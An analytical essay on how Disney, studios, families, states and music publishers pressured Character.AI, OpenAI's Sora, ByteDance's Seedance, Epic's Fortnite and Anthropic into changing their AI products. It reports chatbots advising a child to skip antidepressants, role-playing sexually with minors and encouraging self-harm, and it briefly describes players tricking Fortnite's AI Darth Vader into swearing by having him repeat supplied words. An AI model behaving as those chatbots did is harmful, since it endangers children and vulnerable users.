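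By the time Axios reported on the letter the following week, Character.AI had removed the characters. A spokesperson said it was "always up to rightsholders to decide how people may interact with their IP" and confirmed that the company had removed them in response to Disney's request. According to TheWrap's *Disney Hits Character.AI With Cease-and-Desist Over Unauthorized Character Use*, the company also hoped to work with rights holders and give them tools for "controlled, engaging and revenue-generating experiences" with their characters. In these statements, Character.AI treated Disney's letter as a dispute about permission, which it could settle by deleting some characters and offering to license others.

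Creative Bloq's *Disney's stand against Character.AI is a small win for artists over AI* took the quick removal as a sign that some AI platforms fear they are breaking the law. That may be right, but Character.AI would have had good reason to comply even if it had expected to win, because deleting the characters was much cheaper than fighting Disney in court.

### What the removal left behind

Sorting the 50 chatbots by who could have objected to them roughly shows how far the letter reached. The numbers are approximate because a few of the names are ambiguous.

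| Who could object | Chatbots | Example from the tests | Covered by Disney's letter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disney | About 15 | Eeyore tells a 13-year-old that her friends came to her birthday party only to mock her | Yes |
| Other owners of characters | About 8 | The Doctor from Doctor Who tells a 14-year-old that he used to hit them when they were in love | No |
| Real people | 12 | An imitation of the American footballer Patrick Mahomes offers a 15-year-old cannabis gummies | No |
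| No obvious rights holder | About 15 | An adult "stepsister" plans to run away with a 14-year-old | No |

Disney's complaint therefore did not cover about 70% of the tested chatbots. Disney's share of the platform's roughly 18 million chatbots was probably much smaller than its share of the test, because the researchers had invented one child who loved Disney films, one who loved Star Wars and one who loved Marvel.

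Other characters behaved worse than Disney's in the published examples. Only three of the 16 sets of conversations that ParentsTogether Action describes at length involve Disney characters. The four that illustrate sexual exploitation involve other characters: the art teacher, the stepsister, the Doctor and the artist. Disney wrote that its characters were sexually exploitive "in some cases", and may have based this on the full transcripts.

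Deleting a character also leaves the language model behind it in place. Character.AI users create a character by giving it a name and describing its personality, and the company's model writes what it says. When Character.AI deleted Rey, the model that had advised a child to skip her antidepressants was still there, and would presumably have given similar advice as a similar character without Rey's name. Nobody seemed to check new characters before they went live. The researchers published a chatbot of their own, and other users could use it immediately.

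Even famous characters can remain available under other names after a removal. Character.AI had earlier removed Harry Potter and the Game of Thrones character Daenerys Targaryen, but TechRadar's *Why your favorite fictional AI friends are vanishing from Character.AI* still found "Harold Putter" and "Dany Dragonlady".

Some of the cruellest chatbots did not involve a company's property, so there was no company that might complain. Fortune (2025) reports that in 2024 the BBC found several impersonating Brianna Ghey, a murdered British teenager, and Molly Russell, who died by suicide at 14. Bereaved families can ask for such a chatbot to be removed, but they first have to find out that it exists, and they don't have Disney's legal resources.

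### Disney's earlier complaint to Meta

Disney had made a similar complaint to Meta in April 2025, after The Wall Street Journal tested Meta's chatbots. The chatbots used celebrity voices, including that of Kristen Bell, who plays Princess Anna in Frozen. Information Age reports that in one test, the chatbot played Anna in Bell's voice and spoke romantically to a user it addressed as a 12-year-old boy. In a statement quoted by Futurism, Disney said it would never authorise such scenes and had demanded that Meta "immediately cease this harmful misuse of our intellectual property".

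Meta called the tests "manipulative", but it blocked accounts registered to minors from sexual role-play with its assistant and restricted sexually explicit audio in celebrities' voices. This was a better result for children than the one at Character.AI because the restrictions applied whichever character the chatbot was playing. Disney probably deserves only part of the credit. NDTV's *Meta Allows Facebook, Instagram AI Chatbots To Have Sex Talks With Children* reports that Meta made the changes after it received the newspaper's findings, which covered many chatbots unrelated to Disney. Meta also could not have solved the problem by deleting a profile, since Anna was a role that its own assistant could take on.

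The problem at Meta extended beyond the character Anna. Later that year, 44 state attorneys general protested about internal Meta documents that had allowed its assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight, according to the Louisiana Attorney General's *Attorney General Murrill leads 44 states in demanding companies end predatory AI*. A complaint about Anna could not have dealt with a company-wide policy, and Disney may not have known about it.

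### Do character chatbots infringe copyright?

Because Character.AI gave in, no court had to decide whether Disney's copyright claim was valid. The answer probably varies between parts of a chatbot.

A picture of Rey taken from a film is an ordinary copy. Copyright doesn't protect her name alone, although trademark law may. Imitating an actor's voice mainly raises a right of publicity issue. It is harder to determine whether the text the chatbot writes infringes copyright.

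Disney would argue that a character consists of consistent and distinctive traits, and that the chatbot reproduces them. In the tests, Rey met the child on Jakku, a planet in Star Wars, with a lightsaber in her cloak, and later offered to teach her to fight with a staff. Hardly anyone would mistake this for a stock heroine. The platform could reply that the legal test in the Batmobile case requires physical as well as conceptual qualities, while a text-only chatbot has only words. It could add that most of the conversation is new, including Rey's discussion of antidepressants, which appears in no Star Wars scene.

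I expect Disney has the stronger argument here, because a novel can also copy a character using only words and a new plot.

Courts have also begun to let similar claims over text proceed. In October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss a claim by George R. R. Martin and other authors that some of ChatGPT's answers infringe their books, the law firm Cullen and Dykman reports. The ruling only lets the claim continue, and Character.AI could still argue that a fan's private conversation is fair use.

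Character.AI points out that its users create all the characters, which matters for deciding who is liable if a chatbot infringes. Herrera, whose law review article discusses this dispute, would hold the platform liable anyway, because it generates, distributes and controls the characters. A court could also treat the parts of a chatbot separately. Notice and takedown might protect the platform for the picture and description, which the user stored, but perhaps not for the replies, which the company's own model wrote.

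### What families and states changed

Families had been suing Character.AI for almost a year before Disney wrote its letter. In October 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer III sued the company. Her son had died by suicide at 14, minutes after exchanging messages with a chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen, a character Disney does not own. Two Texas families sued that December. They alleged that a chatbot had told a teenager to harm himself and had suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time.

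Character.AI announced new safety features for teenagers the same month, and in March 2025 it added weekly activity reports for parents. The timing suggests that the lawsuits prompted these changes, but the changes did not achieve much. Parents received the reports only if the teenager found the setting and entered a parent's email address. As of August 2025, the company still did not verify anyone's age.

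Character.AI announced a much larger change on 29 October 2025, saying it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots by 25 November. ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative had recommended limiting the whole platform to adults. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) links the announcement to the growing number of lawsuits from families. The FTC had also opened an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children in September, and in October senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

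| When | What Character.AI changed | Most likely cause | What the change covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to March 2025 | Added safety features for teenagers and reports for parents | Families' lawsuits | All chatbots, for minors |
| September 2025 | Removed Disney's characters | Disney's letter | Disney's characters, for all users |
| November 2025 | Ended open-ended chat for minors | Families' lawsuits and pressure from regulators | All chatbots, for minors |

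Character.AI confirmed the cause only in the middle row. Disney's letter brought the company more bad publicity, so it may have contributed a little to the age limit a month later. But Disney had demanded the removal of its characters, and Character.AI had already removed them by then.

The age limit covers the art teacher and the stepsister as well as Rey, which makes it far more useful to children than the removal of Disney's characters. However, it depends on recognising who is a child. Child-safety advocates praised the announcement, but it raised questions about how the company would check ages. The limit also did nothing for vulnerable adults.

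When Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, its complaint cited press coverage of Disney's letter and the removal (Kentucky Attorney General, 2026), an effect Disney may not have planned. A written warning from a famous firm can help a state show that a company knew about a danger. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* predicted that other states would follow. In December 2025, a coalition of 42 attorneys general had already written to Character.AI and a dozen other companies to demand stronger safeguards, according to the Connecticut Attorney General.

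Character.AI also agreed to settle with families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, as *Character.AI to Settle State Lawsuits Over Teen Suicide After $2.7B Google Agreement* reports. The terms are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the families obtained product changes as well as money.

### The bankruptcy and the sale

In 2026, Disney hired Character.AI's chief executive, and on 18 September the two companies signed a services agreement that included an "Exclusivity and Prepayment Agreement", according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, reportedly at Disney's request.

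A buyer could have a good reason to make such a request. Under Chapter 11 of the American bankruptcy code, a company can keep operating while a court supervises the sale of its assets, and the court can let buyers take those assets free of earlier claims. A family suing Character.AI would then generally have to seek payment from the company's remaining money, not from the buyer. This protection is valuable when the seller faces as many lawsuits as Character.AI did.

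Character.AI's new chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" for the company's troubles, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* adds that the company had more than $50 million in debt and also blamed high development costs. Families and states were responsible for some of the legal and regulatory pressure, but there is little sign that losing Disney's characters contributed much to the company's troubles.

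Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's technology, along with certain legal claims the company held. In 2024, Google had taken a non-exclusive licence and rehired Character.AI's two founders in a deal worth $2.7 billion, more than 100 times Disney's offer.

Disney did not offer to buy the platform. Tech Times UK's *Disney Wanted Its Characters Gone From Character.AI* (2026) reports that the company warned the platform would shut down completely unless somebody else bought it.

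Disney was the "stalking horse", a bidder whose offer sets the minimum for an auction. In return, it would receive $700,000 if a rival won. Any rival had to offer at least $21.7 million, which was $1 million more than Disney's bid and fee combined. Forty states, the District of Columbia and the US Trustee, the government's bankruptcy watchdog, objected to the bidding rules. At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon indicated that the court would overrule the objections (Rijo, 2026, *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*). The court entered the order on 4 November. The final draft no longer contained a paragraph that would have treated a creditor's silence as consent to the sale.

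The states were also worried about who would get the users' conversations. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its users' data. They told the court that it should deal with privacy and the protection of minors before allowing a sale of the data, according to Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*. But the standard contract that Character.AI published for buyers on 5 November included none of the nine conditions (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The ruling on the bidding rules did not settle whether the conditions would apply, because the court can still add conditions when it approves a sale.

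Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a newly formed company, emerged as a buyer for the platform in mid-November. It agreed to pay $10 million for the app, the AI models, the users' chats and Character.AI's accounts with advertising networks (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs*). The deal would transfer the chats without further consent from users, and the buyer's privacy promises would end when the sale closed (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

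The auction raised the price considerably. On 2 December Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, and Disney its licence for the original $20 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of the larger bid is in cash and that the platform has 21 million accounts. The buyer belongs to an investment fund, Octave Fund I, according to Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026). Together the two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash, less than the debts the company listed, so families with unsettled claims may recover little.

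In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said the chats would move so that people could keep using their accounts, and that no accounts or data of users under 18 would go to Smirks and Pangs. This meets one of the states' main concerns if Character.AI can tell which accounts belong to children, but a child who gave a false age may be counted as an adult. Neither sale is final, and the court is due to consider both on 7 and 8 December.

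### Disney as a user of the technology

There is little evidence that Disney attacked Character.AI in order to buy it cheaply. Thirteen months passed between the letter and the bankruptcy, and the company had larger problems than Disney. Disney can also fairly say that it has been consistent. It objected to chatbots that used its characters without permission and endangered children, but never to character chatbots in general. With a licence to the technology, it could build its own and control what they say. It also left the platform and the users' chats to someone else, and any rival was free to outbid it.

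Still, Disney's interests have changed. In 2025, Disney and the state attorneys general both wanted Character.AI to stop some of its practices. In October 2026, Disney joined the company's reply to the states' objections. That dispute was about the bidding rules, and Disney was not trying to acquire anyone's chats, so its position does not show that it opposed protections for children. But Disney now had a financial interest in a quick sale, which the states' objections could delay.

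If Disney does build chatbots, it will have strong reasons to make them safe. A licensed Rey chatbot that gave a child dangerous advice would damage Disney far more than an unlicensed one, and the child's parents could sue Disney directly. Disney could also change how the model behaves, which it could not do through its letter.

If Disney sold its own chatbots, its reasons for acting against other people's would be less useful to the public. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Disney sells conversations with a cartoon princess for $5 a month, and a free, unlicensed imitation attracts 50,000 people who would otherwise have subscribed. The imitation would cost Disney $3 million a year even if it were perfectly safe. Disney might have ignored such a chatbot before it had a product of its own, but now it would have a reason to go after the most popular imitations first, whether or not they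 were dangerous.

Disney may also become more careful about what it writes. Kentucky could use Disney's 2025 letter against Character.AI partly because it described the danger so bluntly. A lawyer might one day quote similar statements against a company that has its own chatbots. Such a company could still send a cease-and-desist letter but complain only about copyright, without mentioning children.

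Any improvements Disney makes to the model would probably stay in its own products. Smirks and Pangs is buying Character.AI's models separately, and the announced terms do not require it to copy Disney's safeguards. Disney keeps its copyrights and could demand that the new owner remove an unlicensed Rey, but those copyrights would not cover the art teacher.

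## Characters and likenesses in Sora, Seedance and Fortnite

Disney could get its characters deleted from Character.AI, but it could not change how the underlying model behaved. A licensor can ask for more, because a developer that wants permission to use famous characters may have to accept conditions. In December 2025, Disney announced that it would license more than 200 characters to OpenAI for Sora, which generated short videos from written descriptions. Ten weeks earlier, OpenAI had launched a new version, Sora 2, that used other companies' characters without permission.

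### Different rules for characters and people

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, at first by invitation only, with an app for sharing the videos. Users could include copyrighted characters unless the owner had opted out, but recognisable public figures only if they had opted in. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, described this as treating "likeness and copyright distinctly", according to Music Business Worldwide's *OpenAI's Sora promises unprecedented realism in AI-generated videos*.

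Reuters' *OpenAI's new Sora video generator to require copyright holders to opt out* (2025) notes that OpenAI began telling studios and talent agencies about the opt-out only in the week or so before the launch. *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025) explains that owners could not protect all their work with one request. They had to fill in a form, and either name each character they wanted blocked or flag particular videos. Early users had already put Ronald McDonald into an episode of the dating show Love Is Blind.

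This made objecting time-consuming for large owners. A studio with 3,000 characters that spent 20 minutes on each request would need 1,000 hours to get back to where it was before Sora existed. An illustrator with one comic strip would need only 20 minutes, but would first have to find out that the form existed. Like notice and takedown, the rule left the work of objecting to the owner.

The talent agency WME opted out all its clients at once. According to Futurism's *Opting In to Opt Out*, other agencies complained that OpenAI had misled them before the launch by telling some rights holders that they would have to opt out and others the opposite.

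OpenAI changed course three days after the launch. In *Sora update #1*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised rights holders more detailed control over their characters, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", including the choice to forbid their use entirely. He also offered to share revenue with owners who allowed their characters to be used, and warned that some forbidden videos would still get through.

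The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, was not satisfied. Three days later, in *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025), its chairman, Charles Rivkin, insisted that preventing infringement "remains their responsibility – not rightsholders'".

OpenAI gave way without a court order. It faced the risk of lawsuits, but it also had a commercial reason, because it hoped that owners would eventually let users play with their characters in return for a share of the income. It could hardly ask Disney for a licence while requiring it to submit a form for each character.

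### Bryan Cranston and Martin Luther King Jr.

Performers already had the stricter opt-in rule, but it did not always work. During the invitation-only period, users generated the face and voice of Bryan Cranston, the star of Breaking Bad, who had not opted in. He went to the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October, Cranston, the union, two large talent agencies and an agents' association issued a joint statement with OpenAI, reproduced in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025). OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its guardrails. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* quotes Cranston thanking the company.

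OpenAI also joined the union and the agencies in supporting the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill that would let people control digital replicas of their voice and likeness. MPR News (2025) describes the bill as similar to a Californian law that requires performers' consent. Such a law would help performers more than studios, because performers have weaker existing rights.

The opt-in rule did not cover historical figures. Michigan Public reports that within three weeks of the launch, users had made realistic videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store, speeding away from police and saying racist things. OpenAI blocked further videos of him on 16 October. TheWrap's *OpenAI Pauses Sora 2 Depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* points out that the company acted only after King's estate complained and asked it to, when the videos were already circulating.

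OpenAI then said that representatives of other dead people's estates could also ask it not to use their likenesses, though it saw "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures" (CP24's *OpenAI's Sora bans Martin Luther King Jr. deepfakes after his family complained* (2025)). King's estate had an unusually strong position because Georgia's highest court held in 1982, in a case about plastic busts of King, that the right of publicity survives a person's death. Not every state recognises a right of publicity after death.

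| Who appears in the video | Rule at the launch | Position by the end of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A copyrighted character | Allowed unless the owner opts out | OpenAI promises the owner control, similar to opt-in |
| A living public figure | Only with consent | Same rule, with stronger filters |
| A dead public figure | Allowed | Allowed unless the estate objects |
| An invented person | Allowed | Allowed |

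OpenAI's general content rules also applied to all four rows. But the last row matters because much of the harm in the King videos did not depend on King. A video of an invented Black man robbing a grocery store can spread the same stereotype, but there is no estate to object to it.

Japanese publishers and studios objected to how Sora was trained. Their anti-piracy association, CODA, wrote to OpenAI on 27 October that many Sora videos closely resembled Japanese works, and concluded that OpenAI had trained the model on those works. CODA (2025) asked OpenAI to stop training on its members' content without permission and to respond sincerely to their complaints. It also rejected an opt-out, because Japanese law generally requires permission beforehand and does not excuse an infringer who stops when somebody objects.

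OpenAI's announced changes concerned what Sora could show, so they did not meet CODA's first request. Filtering outputs costs much less than retraining a model without the disputed material. Filtering is also easier to confirm, because anyone can ask for a famous cartoon character and see the result, while only OpenAI knows exactly what it trained on.

### The agreement between Disney and OpenAI

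On 11 December 2025 Disney (2025) announced a three-year licensing agreement with OpenAI. Sora users could make short videos with Disney characters, ChatGPT would produce still images of them, and Disney+ would stream a selection of the videos. Disney would also buy OpenAI's software, invest $1 billion in the company and receive warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at an agreed price. That same week, Disney sent Google a cease-and-desist letter over its characters. Google soon removed dozens of AI-generated videos of them, according to reports cited by Axios.

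The licence covered "animated, masked and creature characters", along with costumes, props and vehicles, but no actors' faces or voices. Luke Skywalker, for example, could appear only in an animated or illustrated version. The law firm Adams and Reese links the exclusion to the right of publicity, the union's concerns and the legal risks of copying voices, and expects other AI licences to exclude actors' faces and voices too.

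Disney and OpenAI made several promises about safety in the announcement. More specific controls became public through the press, in Axios' *Disney comes to Sora*:

| Term | How it became public | Main beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| No actors' faces or voices | Companies' announcement | Performers |
| "Age-appropriate policies" and other reasonable controls across the service | Companies' announcement | Children and other users |
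| Robust controls against illegal or harmful content | Companies' announcement | Users and the public |
| A joint steering committee to monitor users' videos | Axios report | Disney |
| A long appendix of uses Disney would not accept for its characters | Axios report | Disney |

The promise of controls "across the service" is the most interesting as a public standard because it would also apply to videos without a Disney character. Disney had not asked Character.AI for anything comparable. But OpenAI committed only to "continuing" its leadership in such measures, so the promise may not have required anything new. The companies did not define "harmful" or "age-appropriate" in the announcement, and they did not name an outside auditor.

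The appendix was probably much more precise, since Disney has spent decades telling licensees what its characters may not do. Disney would have good reason to forbid a video of Buzz Lightyear jumping off a garage roof with a bedsheet as a parachute, because children might copy it and their parents would blame Disney. If a user asked for an unknown astronaut doing the same thing, only OpenAI's general controls would apply. The appendix might also have ruled out harmless things that Disney finds embarrassing, such as Buzz advertising a competitor's theme park. Outsiders can't tell how much of the appendix concerned safety, because the companies did not publish it.

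A committee also could not have watched every video. Filters would have had to do most of the screening, while the committee reviewed samples or complaints and asked for changes. Disney's representatives would still have seen failures that journalists and parents never hear about, and could have raised them before a scandal.

Disney's financial interest in OpenAI might have made it a more lenient supervisor. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) mentions an earlier report that Disney would receive only warrants as payment for the licence, and these are worth more if OpenAI does well. A public dispute over unsafe videos could therefore have cost Disney money. But I doubt this would have mattered much in a serious case. The $1 billion investment was about 1% of Disney's annual revenue of $94.4 billion, and most of that revenue depends on families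 trusting its characters.

These controls were never properly tested. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Sora to simplify its product range, and that it and Disney were winding down their partnership. The deal had depended from the start on further contracts and board approvals. The companies had expected the first licensed videos in early 2026, so the controls had at most about twelve weeks to operate.

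OpenAI no longer wanted the product. Disney had not withdrawn the licence over safety, and OpenAI had not broken any publicly known condition. A law on children's use of video generators would still have applied to Sora's competitors, but the promises in this agreement bound only OpenAI.

### Darth Vader in Fortnite

An earlier licensed character, a talking Darth Vader, did reach the public when, on 16 May 2025, Epic Games added him to Fortnite, an online game popular with children and teenagers. Players could recruit him to their team and speak to him through a microphone. Google's Gemini model generated his replies, and ElevenLabs software read them aloud in the voice of James Earl Jones, the actor who voiced Vader in the films and died in September 2024. Disney had licensed the character, and Jones's family had agreed to the use of his voice.

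Within hours, players had tricked Vader into swearing and saying other offensive things, partly by getting him to repeat words they supplied. Recordings spread quickly online. Epic said it released a fix within 30 minutes of the problem appearing in the game.

Epic could fix the problem quickly because it controlled the game, could update it for everyone at once, and faced no dispute over who was responsible. It had one character to correct, while Character.AI had millions. Epic also had little to lose by stopping Vader from swearing, since few players would leave over it, whereas an embarrassed Disney could have refused to license more characters.

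The failure was also easy to notice, because players streamed their games to large audiences and anyone who heard Vader swear knew something had gone wrong. Bad advice is harder to catch. If Vader had quietly encouraged a lonely teenager to distrust her friends, as Eeyore did in the tests on Character.AI, she might not have recorded it, and a swear-word filter would have missed it. The half-hour repair is good evidence that a licensed developer can fix an obvious embarrassment quickly, but weak evidence that it can do the same for slower, more private harms.

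On 19 May SAG-AFTRA filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles disputes between unions and employers. It accused Llama Productions, an Epic subsidiary, of replacing union members' work with an AI voice without giving notice or bargaining over it. The union accepted that Jones's family could license his voice, but objected that other actors had been earning money by imitating Vader in video games and had a right to negotiate before software took over the work.

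Epic needed permission from both Disney and the Jones family. The actors who imitated Jones owned neither the character nor the voice, so Epic could license both without the actors' consent, even though the deal affected their jobs. They could rely only on labour law.

### Seedance and the studios' letters

The Chinese company ByteDance launched the video generator Seedance 2.0 on 12 February 2026 without a licence from the studios. It was at first available only as a limited test in China, according to SpaceDaily, but its videos spread worldwide within days. In one, Tom Cruise appeared to fight Brad Pitt.

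The day after the launch, Disney wrote to ByteDance, accusing it of supplying Seedance with a "pirated library" of Disney characters. The letter listed videos of characters including Spider-Man, Darth Vader and Peter Griffin from Family Guy. Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony Pictures also sent letters. On 20 February, the MPA sent its first cease-and-desist letter to a major AI company. Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports that ByteDance had already promised better safeguards, but the MPA wanted "far more than general statements". It gave ByteDance a week to confirm in writing exactly what action it had taken.

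Warner Bros. complained that generative AI companies infringe copyright to promote a product, then add safeguards once lawyers get involved. The Decoder's *Hollywood's MPA calls Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 a machine built for systemic infringement* adds that OpenAI had done this more than once. Sora had reached the top of Apple's App Store while users could easily put famous characters in their videos.

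A developer can profit from launching without filters even if it complies promptly when studios object. In a hypothetical case, two weeks of superhero videos attract a million extra users worth $10 each. Studios then send cease-and-desist letters, and the developer installs filters for $2 million, leaving it with a net gain of $8 million. The letters can stop further videos, but the studios would have to win damages or a settlement to take back what the developer gained from the earlier ones.

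Suing ByteDance might also have been slow, and an American judgment can be hard to enforce against assets in China. The studios had more leverage outside China, where ByteDance wanted to sell Seedance and the studios could sue its local businesses and complain to politicians. In mid-March ByteDance suspended the global launch while engineers added safeguards, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance suspends global launch of Seedance 2.0 amid Hollywood copyright clash* (2026), which relies on two unnamed sources.

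In *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, two US senators dismissed ByteDance's promised safeguards as "a delay tactic" and told the company to close the service immediately, which it did not do.

Atlas Cloud's *Is Hollywood Trying to Shut Down Seedance 2.0?* (2026) reports that ByteDance relaunched the model with filters for copyrighted material, a block on real people's faces and watermarks that record where a video came from. Americans got access on 7 April, about eight weeks after the first launch. Atlas Cloud also says no studio had sued over Seedance 2.0 by mid-July. The company is a vendor writing for customers who build on the model, so it has some interest in making the dispute look settled.

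If that description is right, the block on faces protected many people who had never complained. The studios and SAG-AFTRA were worried about stars like Cruise and Pitt, but a filter that rejects every real face also stops teenagers from putting a classmate in a humiliating video. It also blocks people who only want to animate a photograph of themselves. ByteDance may have chosen the broad version because detecting a face is easier than working out whose it is and whether that person has agreed. At Character.AI the easiest response to a complaint was to delete a few characters, while ByteDance's easiest response may have covered more people than the complaint did. The filters for copyrighted material don't give this extra protection, because they detect only particular characters.

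On 17 August 2026 ByteDance and the MPA signed a memorandum of understanding on guardrails for Seedance and for Seedream, ByteDance's image generator. It covers the models as offered through TikTok, TikTok's separate US joint venture, CapCut (a video editor) and Dreamina (an image and video service). Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026) reproduces much of the announcement, in which the two sides said the newer models, Seedance 2.5 and Seedream 5.0 Pro, offer better protection. Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026) reports that the two sides will keep working together on safeguards.

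*MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* (Knapp, 2026) notes that the companies did not share specific details. The public therefore does not know which characters the filters must recognise, how many mistakes the MPA will tolerate or what happens if ByteDance does not keep its commitments. The studios can test the filters by asking Seedance to generate their characters, and they can still sue, as Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued MiniMax.

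The announcement also has nothing about children or dangerous content, which Disney and OpenAI had at least mentioned in theirs. The difference is probably because Disney was licensing its characters for use in Sora and would have shared the blame for a video that hurt a child, so it had a reason to ask about safety in general. The studios had no such reason, since they only wanted their characters out of Seedance.

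## Court-backed output filters in the music publishers' case against Anthropic

Since January 2025, a federal court order obtained by a group of music publishers has required Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, to keep filters that stop Claude from reproducing the publishers' song lyrics. This is firmer than the studios' agreement with ByteDance, which no court supervises.

Eight publishers belonging to Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic on 18 October 2023. They alleged that Anthropic had copied their lyrics to train Claude, and that Claude reproduced them when users asked. They listed 500 of the millions of songs they control. The News International's *Anthropic faces its next fair use test over song lyrics* (2026) names Beyoncé, the Rolling Stones and the Beach Boys among the artists.

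A month later the publishers asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case is under way. They wanted Anthropic to keep its guardrails against lyrics and to stop training new models on their songs. The two sides agreed on the guardrails on 30 December 2024 but left the dispute about training for Judge Eumi Lee to decide. She approved the agreement three days later.

Anthropic already had the guardrails by then. The publishers say it added them only after they sued, according to *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) on PayAuthors, a website that tracks AI copyright cases. If so, the suit probably changed what Claude produced well before any court order.

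### What Anthropic has to do

Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) sets out the terms in about a page:

| Subject | Anthropic's duty | What the order leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Current models and products | Keep the existing guardrails | What the guardrails are and how often they fail |
| New models and products | Apply guardrails to users' text and Claude's text, consistent with the existing ones | How similar they must be |
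| Changes to the guardrails | Avoid changes that "materially diminish the efficacy" | How to measure efficacy |
| A failure that the publishers report | Respond "expeditiously", investigate and give a detailed written answer | How many days this may take |
| A failure that Anthropic does not want to fix | State this clearly | Whether Anthropic must give reasons |

If Claude prints an entire chorus when a user asks for it as part of a bedtime story, Concord can report this in writing, even if the song is not one of the 500 in the lawsuit. Anthropic must investigate, and Concord must cooperate in good faith, for example by supplying the prompt. Anthropic then has to explain when and how it will fix the problem, or say that it won't. Concord can ask Lee for a fast decision, and the terms don't require it to wait for Anthropic's answer first. She can enforce the order by "all lawful and appropriate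 means", which for a court order normally include holding a company in contempt.

The court order requires Anthropic to carry its guardrails over to every new model, and Anthropic can't ignore a complaint. Disney's letter to Character.AI created no such duties. Character.AI deleted the characters, but if a user had uploaded a new Rey character the next day, Disney would have had to complain again and hope for the same response. However, Disney got its result within about a week, while the publishers waited more than 14 months for an order that preserved filters Anthropic already had.

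The order also sets no minimum standard. Its baseline is whatever Anthropic was doing in January 2025, which the order does not describe. No outside auditor tests the filters, so the publishers must find failures themselves by asking Claude for their songs.

The order covers only lyrics that these publishers own or control, so a songwriter whose publisher is not part of the case cannot use its complaint procedure. If Claude prints the words of a Beach Boys song, the publishers can demand a written explanation and go to the judge. The order does not apply if Claude recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine or falsely says that it has checked the dose, and a filter that compares Claude's answers with a collection of lyrics would not detect the error. Anthropic has other safeguards against dangerous answers, but this order gives nobody a right to an explanation when those fail.

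### The dispute over training

On 25 March 2025 Lee refused the publishers' remaining request, to stop Anthropic from training new models on their lyrics. To get a preliminary injunction, they had to show irreparable harm, or harm that later payment could not remedy. The publishers argued that unlicensed training damaged their reputation and the market for licences. Lee was not persuaded, partly because no court had settled whether developers need a licence for training. She also found it unclear which songs the ban would cover, so Anthropic would have found it hard to obey.

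The next day she dismissed most of the publishers' other claims but let them amend their complaint. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Nixes Most of Music Publishers’ AI Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that they had failed to show that Claude's users infringed their copyrights or that Anthropic knew about it. After the publishers amended the complaint, Lee allowed the claims to proceed. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that they had plausibly alleged that Anthropic knowingly let Claude produce lyrics and profited from this.

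In 2026 both sides asked Lee to decide central questions without a trial. The main one is fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying, depending partly on its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. The publishers say Anthropic trained Claude on lyrics so that it could answer requests for them, and that AI-written songs now flood streaming services and compete with theirs. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that the training was fair use and that users, not the company, cause any lyrics to appear. Anthropic also says it had no particular need for the lyrics. According to PayAuthors, the publishers answer that this defeats its defence, since a company can hardly justify copying what it did not need. Anthropic responds that it needed essentially all the public text on the web and collected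 the lyrics as a by-product.

In June 2025 two other Californian judges accepted fair use defences for training on books. The publishers say their case is different because the authors in those cases showed no infringing output, while the publishers can point to lyrics that Claude produced. If Lee accepts this distinction, developers will have a strong reason to install good filters early, because effective filters leave copyright owners less output to show a judge.

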